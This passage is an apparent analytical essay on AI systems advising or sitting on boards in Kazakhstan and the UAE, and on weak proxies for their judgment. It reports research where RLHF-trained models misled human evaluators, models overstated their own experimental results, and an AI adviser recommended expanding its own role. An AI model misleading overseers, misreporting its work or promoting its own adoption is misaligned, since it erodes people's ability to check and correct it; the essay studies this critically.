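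No published record of SKAI's votes, its reasons or their results has been found, though the fund could still compare the votes with later results if it kept a record of them. The prime minister's office praises the accuracy and independence of SKAI's analysis but gives no figures. The board rated its own performance in a questionnaire in 2025, but according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, it covered 2024, before SKAI joined.

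*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, November 2026) reported that SKAI was still on the board as a pilot, although Kazakhstan's financial regulator considers the appointment unlawful.

### An adviser on every federal board

The UAE has the broadest plan. In the Government of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE Government*, the country's prime minister says a National Artificial Intelligence System will be an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It will also advise the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, and analyse their decisions in real time. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes the system as serving on all these boards.

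Middle East AI News' *AI advisors for all UAE government* mentions "successful trials" with the cabinet before the announcement. No results from those trials, or criteria for failure, appear to have been published.

A system that advises every board can also repeat one mistake everywhere. If it underestimates the chance of a fall in oil prices, dozens of boards may hear the same bad advice in the same month. But a silent trial across so many boards could quickly supply the large number of decisions that a single company lacks.

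### What the proxies can tell a board

Nearly all the evidence these boards and cabinets offered consists of legible proxies, which are easily seen signs of quality that people use instead of measuring judgment. A measurement would be something like a Brier score on questions about the organization's own business, compared with the score from forecasting the base rate.

A proxy for good judgment, such as a well-argued report, is informative only if good advisers produce it more often than bad ones. Suppose 30% of the advisers a board could choose have good judgment. If 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones can write a well-argued report, then an adviser who writes one has a 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.21) = 53% chance of being good. Suppose language models then make such reports so easy to produce that 99% of good advisers and 95% of bad ones can supply one. A report of the same quality now raises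 the chance only from 30% to 31%.

Samruk-Kazyna relied most on the volume of training data as a proxy for judgment. Old board papers are useful to an adviser if they record how the decisions turned out, because the adviser can then learn which kinds of project tend to run late or lose money. If they record only the decisions, a system trained on them will imitate the board, including its mistakes. The archive is also fairly small. The board considered 699 issues from 2019 to 2025, so if earlier years were similar, the archive since 2008 holds about 1,800. The rejected proposals among them have no results.

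The fund also gave up the chance to backtest SKAI on its private files when it uploaded every board document since 2008. If it had held back the papers from, say, 2020 onwards, it could have asked SKAI to judge the decisions made in those years and compared its answers with what happened. It may still be able to run this test with a copy of SKAI that has no access to the later papers.

Speed is valuable when the main danger is that nobody reads everything. Before Target opened its Canadian stores, a fast system could have checked tens of thousands of product entries and found that most were wrong. Speed also lets a system examine many scenarios or combine many forecasts, which helped the best systems in forecasting tournaments. But a board that meets every few weeks doesn't need an answer within seconds, and speed won't correct a system's misunderstanding of the market.

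A maker's name would be good evidence if its earlier systems had a measured record on similar decisions, but the name usually reflects success at something else. In the Kickstarter test, general reputation was a poor guide to which models ranked new ventures well. The named maker can also change while the system stays in use. IHC introduced Aiden as the work of G42 and Microsoft, and a year later said that aleria had developed it entirely in the UAE, so a director who had trusted Aiden because of Microsoft would have needed another reason to trust it.

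The three bodies cited no benchmark ranks, but companies that sell AI models often do. Of the kinds of evidence offered, a rank comes closest to measuring quality, because someone has at least scored the model's answers. How well it reflects judgment depends on how closely the benchmark resembles the board's decisions. A high rank in a forecasting tournament is better evidence that a model can predict short-term events than that it can decide what a company should do. Even on a test of judgment, the top model may do barely better than guessing, as the 60% score on TASTE shows.

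The remaining evidence is fluent explanation, which every modern language model can supply. A person who explains a plan clearly and answers detailed questions about it has usually studied the subject. A good explanation also gives directors individual claims to check. When they can't check a claim, they depend on being able to tell a convincing explanation from a correct one, and researchers have tested directly whether people can do this.

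### How convincing advice is, and how accurate

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early warning about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's approval of its answers. The researchers gave people a few minutes to judge a model's computer programs and its answers to questions about long texts. The training didn't make the model better at either task, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs. Those models are now old, but developers still train models on human approval.

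In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) measured trust separately from accuracy by asking people how likely a model's answers were to be right. People who read the model's usual explanations were too confident in its answers, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates improved. Explanations can therefore be a useful sign of accuracy, but someone has to match their wording to the model's confidence first.

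*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports a more worrying comparison with doctors. In the study, 300 people without medical training read answers to health questions, some written by doctors and others by a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. The participants couldn't reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's. They said they would probably follow even the model's inaccurate answers, which they rated about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers.

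*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that company directors would do better than patients, even though directors know more about business than most patients know about medicine. More than 300 managers and executives forecast the price of Nvidia's shares a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues while the others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident than those who talked to colleagues, and their forecasts turned out worse. The difference in accuracy, unlike the increase in confidence, depends heavily on how one share price moved, because everyone forecast the same company's shares.

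AI systems can also be wrong about their own work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results, which Epoch AI could tell because it had measured the gains and could compare them with the human method's. A board reading an AI system's report on its own market-entry plan has no such measurement or comparison, so it could miss that one plan is several times better than another if both reports describe a success.

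### Credibility in Gans's model

Accurate advice is useful only if people act on it. In *AI as Strategist*, the economist Gans (2025) models how an AI strategist could influence a company. The model is a thought experiment, and its numbers are assumed rather than measured.

A strategist with formal authority over a decision simply makes it. A strategist without authority can only recommend a choice, which the responsible manager follows with probability ρ. This probability represents the strategist's credibility. If the strategist is right with probability s and the manager with probability m, the company makes the right choice with probability

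ρs + (1 − ρ)m

when the strategist only advises, and with probability s when the strategist decides. Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from authority:

(1 − ρ)(s − m).

The gain shrinks as credibility grows, and disappears when managers always follow the advice. Gans reaches the same conclusion in a fuller model. In that model, AI strategists need authority least where they are strongest, because managers can see from the data that the advice is good and follow it willingly.

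Gans illustrates this with a manufacturer's supply chain, where data are plentiful, and its entry into a new market, where they aren't. The last two columns apply the formula above to the assumed values. Without advice, the managers would be right 80% of the time about the supply chain and 60% about the market.

| Decision | Strategist | Strategist is right | Managers follow | Right choice with advice only | Right choice with authority |
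|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | AI | 90% | 85% | 88.5% | 90% |
| Supply chain | Human | 75% | 70% | 76.5% | 75% |
| New market | AI | 70% | 40% | 64% | 70% |
| New market | Human | 80% | 80% | 76% | 80% |

In the new market, the AI is better than the managers, but they ignore it so often that its advice adds only four percentage points. Giving the AI authority would add another six. Gans therefore suggests that companies sometimes give an AI system authority early, under human oversight, and rely more on its advice once managers have learned to trust it. To build that trust, companies could document its track record and have it explain its reasoning.

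In the model, a strategist can also help by getting everyone to follow one plan, because a company's choices have to fit together. Tests of accuracy would miss this benefit. In another of Gans's examples, a retail chain gains when its store format suits the markets it has chosen, even if the strategist knows less about store formats than the manager in charge of them. An adviser that everyone trusts could be valuable just for coordinating their choices.

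The model wrongly treats the strategist's confidence as its chance of being right. Suppose the AI in the new market is 70% confident but right only 40% of the time, while the managers alone would be right 60% of the time. If they follow the AI 40% of the time, the company makes the right choice in 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 60% = 52% of cases. That falls to 44% if persuasive explanations raise the AI's credibility so that managers follow it 80% of the time, and to 40% if it has full authority. The managers' initial distrust therefore protects the company from some of the AI's errors.

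A published track record raises trust in an accurate AI system and lowers it in an inaccurate one, but the experiments above show that fluent explanations can raise trust in both. Giving a system authority before it has a record, as Gans suggests for some decisions, removes the managers' protection when the company knows least about the system.

### The case for accepting proxies

Boards have never required a scored track record from people. Samruk-Kazyna chooses its human directors by their experience, education, skills and reputation, which are also proxies. It would be odd to require an AI adviser to be right about 87 of 153 decisions before using it, when a human director is accepted after a few interviews.

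The comparison with human directors is fair up to a point. A director's long career is some evidence of good results, because people who make many bad decisions tend to lose their jobs, though luck can hide bad judgment. People also know from long experience how a good education or a confident manner relates to a colleague's judgment. They have little such experience with AI systems, which can have one skill without the others that usually accompany it in people. A system that writes like an experienced strategist may be no better than a beginner at predicting what a rival will do.

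Waiting for proof also has a price. Suppose a company makes four strategic decisions a year, and each right decision is worth $10 million more than a wrong one. An adviser who is right 60% of the time instead of 50% adds $4 million a year, so a company that waits 38 years to be sure of the adviser's skill gives up $152 million. But an adviser who is right only 40% of the time would cost the company $4 million a year, and the proxies might look the same for both.

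Companies can avoid much of this dilemma by using AI systems for work whose results directors can judge themselves. Birchall describes a director at a company that makes many acquisitions who asks an AI system to argue against every deal. The system only has to raise objections that the directors might otherwise miss and can then look into, so it doesn't need good judgment about whether to buy. Proxies such as speed and wide reading are reasonable evidence that a system can do that job, but much weaker evidence for giving it a vote. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors for the search firm Odgers, asked Birchall, "How can you test what an algorithm tells you is right?"

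### Trusting the right system

Tests of judgment may become more important as AI systems get easier to build. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes a time when AI systems do most of the work of developing tools that help people find out what is true. Anyone with enough computing power could then build a strong tool quickly. Forethought expects the hard parts to be getting people to trust the right tools and making sure the tools are accurate in areas where nobody can easily check.

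One danger it describes is "trust lock-in". People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others have adopted, so a mediocre system that arrives early may be hard to replace with a better one. The problem gets worse if the system promotes itself. IHC's announcements contain a mild example. In 2024 Aiden recommended more use of AI across the company, and in 2025 Aiden Insight 2.0 recommended integrating its own insights throughout IHC's governance (IHC (2025)). Both may have been good advice, but a board should want independent evidence for them.

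Forethought doesn't conclude that organizations should hold back, because some tool will have the advantage of being first anyway, and it may be a worse one if careful people wait. Forethought recommends making systems open to outside audits, and suggests that organizations that can't afford to build such tools could publish evaluations of them instead, which costs less.

Forethought is most optimistic about forecasting, where people can come to trust a good tool by checking its record. It is most worried about conceptual research, where people are poor judges of whether an answer clarifies a question or merely satisfies them. Training an AI system on their approval could therefore reward persuasion. Strategic advice falls between the two. A board can check whether Aiden's task force recovered the overdue payments, but its choice between property and technology may never have a clear result.
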